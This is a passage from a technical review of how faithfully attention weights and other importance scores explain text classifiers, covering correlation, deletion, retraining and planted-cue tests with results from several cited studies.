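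Attention did well only on film reviews, where its comprehensiveness was about twice that of random scores. On FEVER it was practically no better than random, and on e-SNLI the most attended words preserved the label less well than random words did.

Even the film-review result is weaker than it looks, because a random selection from a review includes many articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and attention can beat it just by favouring adjectives and nouns. A matched control would remove that advantage. The percentages are also unsuited to short texts. An average e-SNLI example has 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

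### Correlations with other importance scores

Before these scores existed, Jain and Wallace asked whether attention ranks the words of a text in the same order as their leave-one-out effects. They also compared attention with gradient scores, which they computed with the attention weights held fixed. The table gives the average Kendall τ for each of the two labels:

| Dataset | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, context-free network |
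|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.30 means that the two rankings put 65% of word pairs in the same order. For the first label in 20 Newsgroups, the figure is about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

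The context-free figures are high partly because a word's gradient in those models contains its own attention weight as a factor. Jain and Wallace suspect that the other figures are lower because the BiLSTM mixes information across words.

#### The effect of unimportant words

One objection to τ is that it counts every pair of words equally, so a heat map could highlight exactly the right words and still score low. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens and therefore 15,931 pairs, of which 94% involve none of the top five words. If attention and leave-one-out agreed perfectly on the top five and ordered the other 174 at random, τ would be about 0.06.

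The Diabetes results fit this objection. Attention affected the output most clearly in the positive cases, yet its correlation with leave-one-out scores is lower there (0.38) than in the negative cases (0.44).

Jain and Wallace reply that noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects. On most datasets, however, gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed better with each other than either did with attention, and τ was more than 0.2 higher on average. Attention in context-free networks also agreed better with leave-one-out effects, by about 0.375.

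This reply is only partly convincing. Gradients and leave-one-out both measure how a word affects the output, so they may agree even on the order of the unimportant words. Attention could misrank those words and still pick out the same top words. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement on the top words may be strong, but they saw no obvious way to decide how many words to compare.

Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so words with large values affect it most. They found correlations between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB, 0.71 on SST and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where τ had been close to zero. They describe an LSTM that reads in one direction, so part of the difference may come from the model.

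Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness. It can be close to 1 when both measures spike on the same word, even if the other 178 words are in unrelated orders. Agreement on the spike may be more relevant to someone reading a heat map. The averages also hide a lot of variation between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.28 on 20 Newsgroups.

#### Agreement between methods

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) question the whole approach. They compared attention with LIME and four newer methods that use gradients or similar signals, on the same kind of BiLSTM and on DistilBERT. On the BiLSTM, attention's average τ with the five methods ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 for SST and from 0.10 to 0.25 for IMDB.

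The other methods did not always agree with each other either. On IMDB, LIME's correlations with the rest were only 0.23 to 0.25. On DistilBERT, across five datasets, the average correlation was 0.09 among the five methods and 0.16 between those methods and attention. Judging explanations by agreement would therefore have favored attention over the methods used to evaluate it.

Neely and colleagues conclude that either at most one of the methods is right or several different rankings can all be valid. The second possibility is quite plausible, because the methods measure the effects of different changes, and a word can matter for one change but not for another. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the word completely, and LIME measures the effect of removing it when many other words are missing too.

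A low correlation between two measures is a good reason to test a heat map, but it doesn't show which measure is wrong. High agreement is weak evidence too, since two methods may agree because they do similar calculations. Neely and colleagues left out some comparisons for this reason.

### Redundant words and negation

Deleting words tests their influence more directly than comparing rankings does, but deleting them one at a time can also mislead. For example, a classifier might give "superb acting, superb script, superb music" a 0.97 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.96 with any one "superb" removed, 0.91 with two removed and 0.50 with all three removed. Each "superb" has a leave-one-out effect of only 0.01, although removing all three lowers the probability by 0.47.

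Comprehensiveness measures how much the label's predicted probability falls when the highlighted words are deleted. Suppose a text contains three words with similar meanings and the heat map highlights only two. Their comprehensiveness might be only 0.06, because the third word is enough to keep the label. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the highlighted words. Deleting all the words with similar meanings together, or finding the next most important word after each deletion, can reveal this redundancy.

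Deleting a single word often has very little effect. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy fine-tuned BERT classifiers lost when words were deleted. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on SST and 1.1 on MultiRC, whose texts average 299 tokens. Deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4 and 17.9 points, respectively.

Negation causes a different problem. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities:

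| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.90 |
| "good" | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.55 |
| no words | 0.50 |

Deleting "not" lowers the probability of a negative label by 0.85 and deleting "good" lowers it by 0.35, but deleting both lowers it by only 0.40. The single effects add up to three times the joint effect. By this measure, "good" is evidence for a negative label. That is correct for this text, since "not" needs something to negate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier treats "good" as a negative word. Deleting the whole phrase as well as each word shows that the two words interact.

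Attempts to find a single best explanation face the same difficulty. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note that perturbation-based faithfulness measures often give conflicting results. They put ten of these measures into a common notation and prove that one set of word scores would be optimal under all ten, provided that scores with a certain property exist.

Their proof implies that deleting words with a larger total score always has an equal or larger effect on the output. Their scores are non-negative, so the total for "not" and "good" together is at least the total for "not" alone. But deleting both words has a smaller effect than deleting only "not", so the guarantee doesn't cover even this two-word text.

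### Highlighted words that work against the label

Suppose deleting "dull" from "dull plot but superb acting" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.67 to 0.90. The leave-one-out effect of "dull" is then −0.23, even though it is the second-darkest word. If we ignored the sign, this would look like strong support for the highlight. Comprehensiveness can also hide the negative effect, because the large effects of "dull" and "superb" may nearly cancel when both words are deleted together.

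Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check whether the word with the largest score raises or lowers the predicted label's probability, as the sign of its score implies. They remove the word and record a violation if its score was positive but the label becomes more probable. Attention weights are never negative, so every such increase counts as a violation.

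| Explanation method | Violations, average over LSTM and convolutional classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 6.9% |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several steps between an uninformative input and the real one. In the last row, the gradient measures how the output changes with the attention weight itself.

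Removing the most attended word made the classifier more confident in 30.9% of cases. These cases probably include both words that oppose the label and words that do almost nothing, because the test ignores the size of the change. An increase of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.3, and the random scores suggest that removing a word with no real effect is about as likely to raise confidence as to lower it.

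The average also covers three ways of removing a word, one of which only sets the word's attention weight to zero. Some of the classifiers handle tasks with two texts, but the results for attention on single texts were similar, with violations in 31% of cases on Yelp and 28% on AG News.

Liu and colleagues also separated the sign of the gradient from its size:

| Score | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|
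| Attention weight | 31% | 28% |
| Attention weight times the sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% |
| Attention weight times the size of the gradient | 15% | 7% |
| Attention weight times the full gradient | 2% | 3% |

The method in the second row selects the same word as the attention weight but can mark it as evidence against the label. The method in the third row can't show whether a word counts for or against the label, but it often selects a different word. Each change removes a good share of the violations, so attention has two separate problems here. Its weights don't distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it, and its top word is often a poor choice.

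Averages over many deleted words can miss both. Liu and colleagues compared cases with different violation rates in a model that answers questions about images, and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly differed between the cases. When a heat map has one dark word, the signed effect of deleting that word should be reported separately.

### Texts unlike the training data

All these tests run the classifier on artificially altered texts. If the probability drops after a deletion, the missing word may have been important, or the classifier may handle broken sentences badly. Sufficiency tests are especially prone to this problem because they can reduce a whole review to two or three unconnected words.

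The matched control helps, since deleting "Danish" also leaves an odd text. It can't fully solve the problem, because no control leaves exactly the same gap. Replacing the word instead of deleting it is another option, and each replacement has its own side effects:

| Method | "A dull film." becomes | Main side effect in a BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "a film." | The text gets shorter, and words that were apart become neighbours |
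| Unknown-word token | "a", a token for unknown words, "film." | The token carries whatever rare words indicated in training |
| Zero vector | "a", a vector of zeros, "film." | The classifier may never have met this vector inside a sentence |
| Neutral word | "a recent film." | The result depends on the experimenter's choice of word |
| Language model | "a good film.", "a short film." and others | The replacements can add new evidence or restore the original word |

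Replacing a word with an unknown-word token keeps the review's length constant, which matters if the classifier has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. But the token has its own attention weight and per-position score. If rare words were more common in positive reviews, replacing "Danish" with the token could raise the probability of "positive" for a reason unrelated to "Danish". If neutral words are used as replacements instead, several are better than one, since even "recent" or "long" may affect the classifier's output.

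#### Replacements from a language model

Filling the gap with words suggested by a language model such as BERT produces the most natural-looking texts. Input marginalisation, which Pham and colleagues examined, runs the classifier on the text with each suggested word and averages the results, weighted by BERT's probability for each word. It then compares this average with the original output.

Its weakness is that BERT often predicts the original word. In one film review containing the phrase "stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Suppose the classifier's probability is 0.95 with "stepping" and 0.05 with any other word. The weighted average is 0.979 × 0.95 + 0.021 × 0.05 = 0.931, so the measured effect is only 0.02, although any other word would lower the probability by 0.90.

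BERT predicted the missing word correctly about 49% of the time on SST, 60% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, usually with high confidence. When Pham and colleagues randomised the last layer of a classifier three times, highly predictable words such as "hot" and "air" before "balloons" kept scores near zero each time. Those scores depended on how predictable the words were, so they gave almost no information about the classifier.

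These low scores correctly measure how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. But a heat map is meant to show which words the classifier used, and a classifier can rely heavily on a predictable word.

#### Tests that favour similar methods

Pham and colleagues found a further problem, which affects comparisons between methods. They removed the highest-scoring words one by one, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the resulting probability curve. A lower area means that the method found words with larger effects. On SST they got these results:

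| How the test removes words | Scores from input marginalisation | Scores from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method scored best on the test that used its own way of removing words. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can have the same bias. Some of LIME's large lead over attention in the results of DeYoung and colleagues is therefore suspect, because LIME computes its scores by removing words, as the test does. Gradient scores, which do not have this advantage, still beat attention on comprehensiveness in all five tasks, but by much less than LIME did.

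Whether a single word is deleted or replaced may not matter much on average. The BERT classifiers lost 3.5 points of accuracy on SST after one deletion and 2.2 after one replacement, and the difference on e-SNLI was negligible. Pham and colleagues therefore doubt that realistic replacements are needed when only one word is removed. But when they used BERT to fill the many gaps in LIME's altered texts, LIME improved slightly but consistently in tests that retrained the classifier.

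These were BERT classifiers, and a BiLSTM trained from scratch may react differently. Average accuracy also doesn't show what happens to a particular review. It is sensible to try at least two kinds of replacement and to distrust an effect that appears with only one.

#### Comparing different classifiers

Comprehensiveness has no common scale across classifiers, because classifiers differ in what they predict when most of the evidence is gone. Suppose two classifiers both give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive:

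| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without the highlighted words | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Without any words | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Share of the possible drop | 51% | 80% |

Classifier 2 has the lower comprehensiveness, but its highlighted words account for a larger share of what the text contributed. Dividing comprehensiveness by the total drop in probability when all the words are removed corrects for this. The resulting share is unstable when a classifier predicts nearly the same probability with no words as with the full text, so researchers should also report the raw numbers.

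A recent experiment with legal texts shows how easily such scores can change. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict alleged human rights violations. They added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes and explained the predictions with SHAP, which divides the model's output among the words.

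Sufficiency got worse with all five random seeds, while classification performance stayed the same. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs that had no sensible relation to stereotypes had the same effect. Sufficiency alone can't show whether the new explanations were less faithful or the new classifiers reacted differently to fragments of text.

### Retraining after deletion

Another way to deal with unnatural texts is to train a new classifier on them. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed this for images and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text.

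The experimenter starts with a trained classifier and an importance score for every word in the dataset. They replace the highest-scoring 10% of words in each text with a mask token, train a new classifier on the altered texts and measure its performance. They then repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the scores identify important words, performance should fall faster than when random words are masked.

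Pham and colleagues ran a version of this test on SST, using leave-one-out scores to rank the words. Accuracy was 92.6% with no deletions. After retraining, it fell to 74.6% when they deleted the top 10% of words and to 89.2% when they deleted words at random. The retrained classifiers had seen thousands of texts with gaps, so unfamiliar gaps can hardly explain the difference.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for ROAR than for ordinary deletion tests. Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the original classifier relies on "great", a faithful explanation highlights "great". But after ROAR removes that word from the training data, the new classifier can learn to rely on "liked" and perform just as well. When performance doesn't drop, ROAR can't show whether the explanation was unfaithful or the dataset was redundant.

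Their solution, Recursive ROAR, computes new importance scores after each round of retraining. Once "great" is masked, "liked" should get a high score in the new classifier and be masked in the next round. They tested this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative, and those four were redundant with each other. Recursive ROAR removed the features in the right order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

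#### Results for BiLSTM attention

Madsen and colleagues applied the recursive test to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM classifiers and to RoBERTa, a BERT-style language model. They used eight datasets, including SST, IMDB, Diabetes and Anemia, and trained the models with five random seeds. For the BiLSTM, they compared attention with three gradient-based measures.

No measure was consistently the best, and each measure's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. These results are weaker evidence against attention than the earlier correlations, since gradients were not reliably better. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as ordinary gradients and were rarely worth it. Attention concentrated its scores on fewer words than the other measures did, which makes it easier to read when faithfulness is equal.

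The recursive step matters on the Diabetes dataset, whose long hospital summaries contain many redundant words. Gradient scores passed the test there only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed them after each round.

A single number summarises the whole curve for the measure under test. It is the area between that curve and the one for random masking, divided by what that area would be if performance fell immediately to its level with every word masked. A negative value means that masking random words lowered performance more overall.

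#### What the retrained classifiers measure

Retraining shows whether the highlighted words contain information about the label that a new classifier can't easily find elsewhere, not whether the original model relied on them. The result depends on the dataset as much as on the original model.

Attention weights can therefore pass the test even if they had little influence on the original predictions. The same limitation applies to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test, which used a BiLSTM's weights to guide a simpler network.

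A retrained classifier can also learn the label from which words were masked. The explanation method chooses those words, and its choices may depend on the label. If it tends to mask early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones, the new classifier can use the position of the masks to predict the label. Performance then stays high, which makes the explanation look worse than it is. Retraining is also of limited use for investigating a complaint about a single decision, because it tests a different classifier from the one that made the decision.

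### Classifiers trained to expect missing words

A classifier trained on texts with missing words can be given deletion tests without retraining. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) mask words during fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each batch intact. For each of the others, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the words at random. The classifier thus learns to handle texts ranging from complete to almost empty. Hase and colleagues (2021) used a similar method but masked a fixed number of words.

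The test then masks the most important words in steps, recomputes the scores after each step, and compares performance with random masking. Because the tested classifier is the one people will use, the result applies directly to its explanations.

Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the classifier. They record its internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then use a statistical test to see whether its activations on the test texts fall outside the usual range. This can reveal unfamiliar inputs but, as they acknowledge, can't prove that the inputs are familiar.

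They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 datasets and compared nine importance measures. Measures that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, and became more faithful when the classifier had been trained on text with masked words. This result favours simple leave-one-out tests, although they have some advantage here too because the faithfulness test also masks words.

Researchers have since applied the same idea to language model pretraining. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to reconstruct texts with masked words. The model therefore learns that a mask means "no information at this position" before anyone uses masks to measure importance. For an explanation to be faithful, they require that its scores predict the effect of an intervention within a stated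 tolerance and that training has prepared the model for that intervention. An ordinary BiLSTM classifier fails the second requirement for any kind of gap that was absent from its training.

A BiLSTM can be trained with random masks, but this may reduce its accuracy. The method relies on large language models having spare capacity, and a small recurrent network may have less. If a classifier is already in use, training it further on masked texts changes its parameters and may change its highlights, so the old heat maps still need to be tested on the old model.

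## Planted cues: experiments in which the true reason is known

When a heat map and a deletion test disagree, either could be wrong, because nobody knows what the classifier used. Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a classifier on data with a planted cue, a word pattern that alone determines the label, and checking whether the highlights fall on it.

### Making every other word useless

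The experimenter tosses a coin to label each review in the dataset, such as "dull plot but superb acting", then inserts the made-up word "blick" if the label is positive or "zork" if it is negative. "Superb" is then equally common under both labels, so a classifier can beat chance on new reviews only by using the inserted words.

The coin toss is essential because if the cue merely agrees with the real labels, the classifier can ignore it and use the rest of the review. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this fault in an earlier image benchmark that paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy from the animal alone or from the background alone, so there was no single right answer to check a heat map against.

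Their remedy is to keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With two labels, a classifier that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% when r is 0.5. In that case, its probability of reaching even 55% by luck on 1,000 test texts is about 0.1%, and 97% is practically impossible.

The cue should also appear under both labels. If only positive reviews get an inserted word, the classifier can label a review negative because the word is missing, and a heat map cannot highlight a missing word. In image experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that explanation methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Hospital summaries without a diabetes diagnosis pose the same problem.

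### Articles in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues applied this design to attention in a BiLSTM much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, with a linear output layer. They gave each of 12,000 beer reviews a random label, and used 10,000 reviews for training and 1,000 for testing. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative.

The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the words, so the average article was highlighted barely more darkly than the average word. In the reviews that Zhou and colleagues plotted, at best, the articles stood out only from the words next to them.

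A heat map with all its attention on a single article would have scored 100%, so the result can't be explained by the classifier needing only one article per review. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) changed the gendered words in sentences so that these words alone determined the label. It used the same kind of measure to avoid penalising an explanation for leaving out cue words that the model might not have used.

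A better defence is that the BiLSTM copied the cue into every hidden state, which is especially easy when the cue is repeated throughout the review. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened, though running the trained classifier with equal attention weights would have been a simple check.

The defence hardly matters to anyone looking for a shortcut in a real dataset, because the classifier based its labels on "a" and "the" and its heat maps did not clearly show this.

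### Informative and uninformative articles

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. In one half, the articles depended on the label, as before. In the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random and changed every article to that word, so these articles looked like the cue but were unrelated to the label. They built one dataset with the informative articles in the first half and another with them in the second.

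The first training run on the first of these datasets looked like a success for attention. In the reviews they plotted, nearly all the weight was on the informative articles. They then trained each classifier ten more times, and the pattern did not persist. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over all 11 runs, every one of which exceeded 97% accuracy:

| Informative articles | Their share of attention | Their share of words | Attention on uninformative articles | Their share of words |
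|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% ± 2.4 | 7.9% | – | – |
| First half only | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Second half only | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

The runs must have been very uneven, because the mean share was 15.9% with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, and no share can be negative. For example, one run with about 93% of its attention on the informative articles and ten with about 8% each would produce these figures. Someone who trained the classifier only once and happened to get a run like the first would have concluded that its attention was faithful.

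The last row is worse in a different way, because the uninformative articles got about three times the average attention relative to their frequency, nearly the same as the informative ones. An analyst who saw a darkly highlighted "the" early in a review would form a specific but wrong theory about the classifier, which is more harmful than having no theory.

#### Models that select words first

Zhou and colleagues ran the same datasets through two models in which one network selects some of the words and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. One model trains its selector by reinforcement learning, and the other uses a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no choice for each word.

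When all the articles were informative, both models found them almost perfectly at selection rates from 7% to 15% of the words, except for the smooth model at the lowest rate. There, it tended to pick the first few words of every review, though it still found some articles. At 15%, only about half the selected words can be articles, because there aren't enough of them.

When uninformative articles were present, the models still selected almost only articles, but some were the wrong ones. The model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the other, missing informative articles and selecting useless ones. The design guarantees that the selected words contain enough to produce the label, but not that the second network uses all of them.

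### Highlights on words without any evidence

A different experiment planted words that were uninformative about the label. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) added the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every IMDB review and kept the real sentiment labels. The model could attend only to these tokens and the first five words of the review, but the query that set the attention weights came from the whole text.

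In the version that added up the weighted word vectors, the model put 68% of its attention on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" together for negative reviews. All four tokens were in every review, so the presence of any one of them was not evidence of sentiment. But the attention layer had processed the review and encoded its sentiment in the choice of which tokens to weight, so the rest of the network could recover the label from that choice.

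This is the reverse of classifier A, the invented one whose attention weights had almost no effect on the output. Here the weights strongly affect the output, so shuffling them would probably change many labels, yet the highlighted word doesn't explain the label. Even deleting the word "A" might flip a label, since the attention layer would lose the token it uses as a signal.

The setup encourages this behaviour, because five opening words rarely reveal the sentiment and information from the rest of the review could pass only through the weights. In an ordinary BiLSTM classifier, that information can pass much more easily through the hidden states. The figures are also for the training texts. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the four tokens received only 17% in positive reviews, but still received 85% in negative ones.

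### Finding cues of one and two tokens

Random labels make the whole task artificial. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the real task and added a shortcut to it, which is closer to what a developer fears. They enlarged each of three datasets by 20% with copies of existing texts in which inserted tokens determined the label. They used three kinds of cue:

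- **Single token:** the token #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels. This kept the tokens from being entirely new to the model and forced it to learn the combination.

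Two checks establish that the model uses the cue. The model must reach nearly 100% accuracy on test texts whose labels follow only the cue, and a model of the same design trained on the original data must score at chance on those texts. The BiLSTMs trained with the cue reached at least 99.8% on every cued test set, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by 0.6 points on SST and not at all on the other two datasets.

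Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each text by importance score. Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. Mean rank is the average position of the cue's lowest-ranked token. If a two-token cue occupies places 1 and 30, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 30.

The table gives precision for the BiLSTM, with mean rank in brackets. "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector for a word. Integrated gradients start from a vector of zeros, and LIME replaces words with the unknown-word token in 3,000 altered texts.

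| Dataset and cue | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, single token | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.06 (11) |
| SST, in context | 0.50 (11) | 0.76 (8) | 0.72 (11) | 0.84 (6) | 0.10 (16) |
| SST, ordered pair | 0.51 (15) | 0.92 (3) | 0.83 (6) | 0.85 (4) | 0.10 (17) |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.00 (120) |
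| IMDB, in context | 0.50 (22) | 0.35 (212) | 0.67 (118) | 0.66 (82) | 0.01 (161) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 (50) | 0.81 (24) | 0.79 (95) | 0.80 (40) | 0.01 (162) |
| Toxic comments, single token | 0.37 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.03 (27) |
| Toxic comments, in context | 0.54 (26) | 0.68 (16) | 0.95 (3) | 0.85 (8) | 0.07 (36) |
| Toxic comments, ordered pair | 0.56 (13) | 0.88 (5) | 0.95 (3) | 0.66 (33) | 0.06 (36) |

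Three of the four methods found the single token every time. None was reliable on the two-token cues, so a perfect score on the easiest cue is weak evidence of how well a method will find others. On the same film reviews, gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue changed from one token to two.

The mean ranks show how far down a method places the tokens it misses. Integrated gradients had a precision of 0.79 on ordered pairs in IMDB, but a mean rank of 95. If the method always found at least one of the two tokens, then in the texts where it missed the other, that token ranked around 220, close to the bottom of a typical review. The missing token probably had a strongly negative score. In "#0 … #1" the label is 0, and the model may well treat #1 as evidence for label 1. A ranking from most positive to most negative would then put #1 near the bottom, even though the decision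 depends on it.

Results for BERT were almost the reverse. Gradient length scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on all nine tests, while gradient times input never exceeded 0.59. A method that works on one architecture can therefore fail on another. The figures come from a single training run per model, which is a weakness because Zhou and colleagues' results varied so much between runs.

Although this BiLSTM had an attention layer, attention was not among the methods tested. Zhou and colleagues did test attention, but only with a cue repeated throughout the text, which is the hardest case for it. The closest evidence on a lone cue comes from Amini and Kosseim's pair of accurate BiLSTMs, at least one of which gave practically no attention to the only informative word. But they had trained the second model to attend elsewhere, so the pair doesn't show what ordinary training would do.

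### Weaker cues, natural cues and scattered evidence

A token like #0 is unlike anything in a real dataset, and a cue that is always right is easier to learn. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They made one actor's name appear only in positive film review excerpts and another's only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment.

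When names appeared in just 0.3% of the training texts, replacing the original actor's name with the "good" actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of the texts and pointed to the right label 80% of the time, accuracy still fell by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested how well explanation methods separated the planted names from random ones. LIME and a new method based on attention heads did this better than integrated gradients. The new method multiplies a head's attention to a token by what that token contributes to the label, much like the product α_t s_t in a BiLSTM. They warn that the new method could highlight a final full stop if the model had gathered information about the whole sentence there. A planted name is an isolated signal, so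 success with names doesn't rule this out.

Naturally occurring cues are harder to use as a test, because a cue can correlate with a label without the model relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose patterns, keep those that correlate with a label, and then edit each pattern out of the text while preserving its meaning. If the predicted probability of the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment, the procedure found no patterns that the classifiers relied on. Patterns confirmed this way could serve as less artificial cues, but the edits must change nothing else.

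Scattered evidence is the harder problem, but the model's reasoning can still be known completely if its parameters are set by hand. Hao (2020) did this with small LSTMs in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. One of them decides whether a string contains more a's than b's by counting up and down. For "aaab" the answer is yes. Every letter affects the count, but deleting any single letter leaves the answer unchanged. A heat map of attention weights could at best colour all four letters equally, and it could not show that the "b" counted against the answer.

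Hao's networks had no attention layer, but all five methods tested on them, including gradient scores and a form of leave-one-out, produced some wrong heat maps. One network detected whether certain pairs of letters appeared in order. For "aacb", where the two a's and the "b" determine the answer, some methods highlighted the irrelevant "c" or missed an "a".

### Random labels with no cue at all

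An explanation method can also appear to find a pattern where none exists. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token texts with random labels, using ten random seeds. The classifiers performed at chance, as expected. If the explanation methods had no positional bias, the top-scoring token would have been equally likely to be at any position.

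Plain gradients strongly favoured particular positions, especially the start of the text. For strings of full stops and commas, the distribution of top-scoring positions differed from an even spread by 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. For integrated gradients, the differences were 0.11 and 0.16. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, so neither measure revealed this bias.

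Kamp and colleagues did not test attention weights, but the same control works for them. If a BiLSTM with nothing to learn still highlights the final full stop in most texts, that tendency is enough to explain a highlighted final full stop in a real heat map.

### A trial run on one's own architecture

Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers do a "dry run" in which they train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the planned explanation method highlights it. For a BiLSTM classifier, this takes some extra training but no human annotation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such annotation could not reveal what the model relies on.

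The trial should keep the real texts, architecture, training settings and colour scale, and change only the labels and the cue. Labels should be split evenly. If 80% of the texts are negative, a classifier can reach 80% accuracy without looking at anything. Several versions are worth training:

| Version | Change to the texts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lone cue | One new token at a random position, different for each label | Whether attention finds the only informative word |
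| Repeated cue | All articles changed to match the label | Whether a cue can determine the label without standing out |
| Ordered pair | Two new tokens whose order gives the label | Whether both parts of a combination get highlighted |
| No cue | Random labels only | Which positions or words get highlighted for no reason |

In the first three versions, the experimenter should check accuracy on new texts in three ways before making any heat map. Accuracy should be close to 100% with the cue in place and about 50% with it removed. It should drop to nearly zero when the cues of the two labels are exchanged, or when the order of the pair is reversed. This last check is the most convincing, because removing a cue could simply confuse the classifier. If accuracy is not close to 100% with the cue in place, the classifier has not learned the cue and its highlights can't be judged.

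The next step is to compare the cue's share of attention with its share of the words, and to compute precision at k and mean rank. Leave-one-out scores should be computed on the same texts for comparison. If they identify a cue that appears only once and attention doesn't, the failure is due to attention rather than the difficulty of the test. If the cue is repeated, leave-one-out scores may also miss it unless all its occurrences are removed together.

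When attention misses the cue, researchers should also run the trained classifier with equal attention weights on every word. If accuracy stays near 100%, the hidden states carry the cue throughout the text.

Each version needs at least five seeds, with every run reported separately. Suppose a single cue in 100-token texts gets 60% of the attention in eight runs and 1% in two. The average of 48% would hide this split. The real classifier comes from just one run, and its heat maps don't show which kind of run it was.

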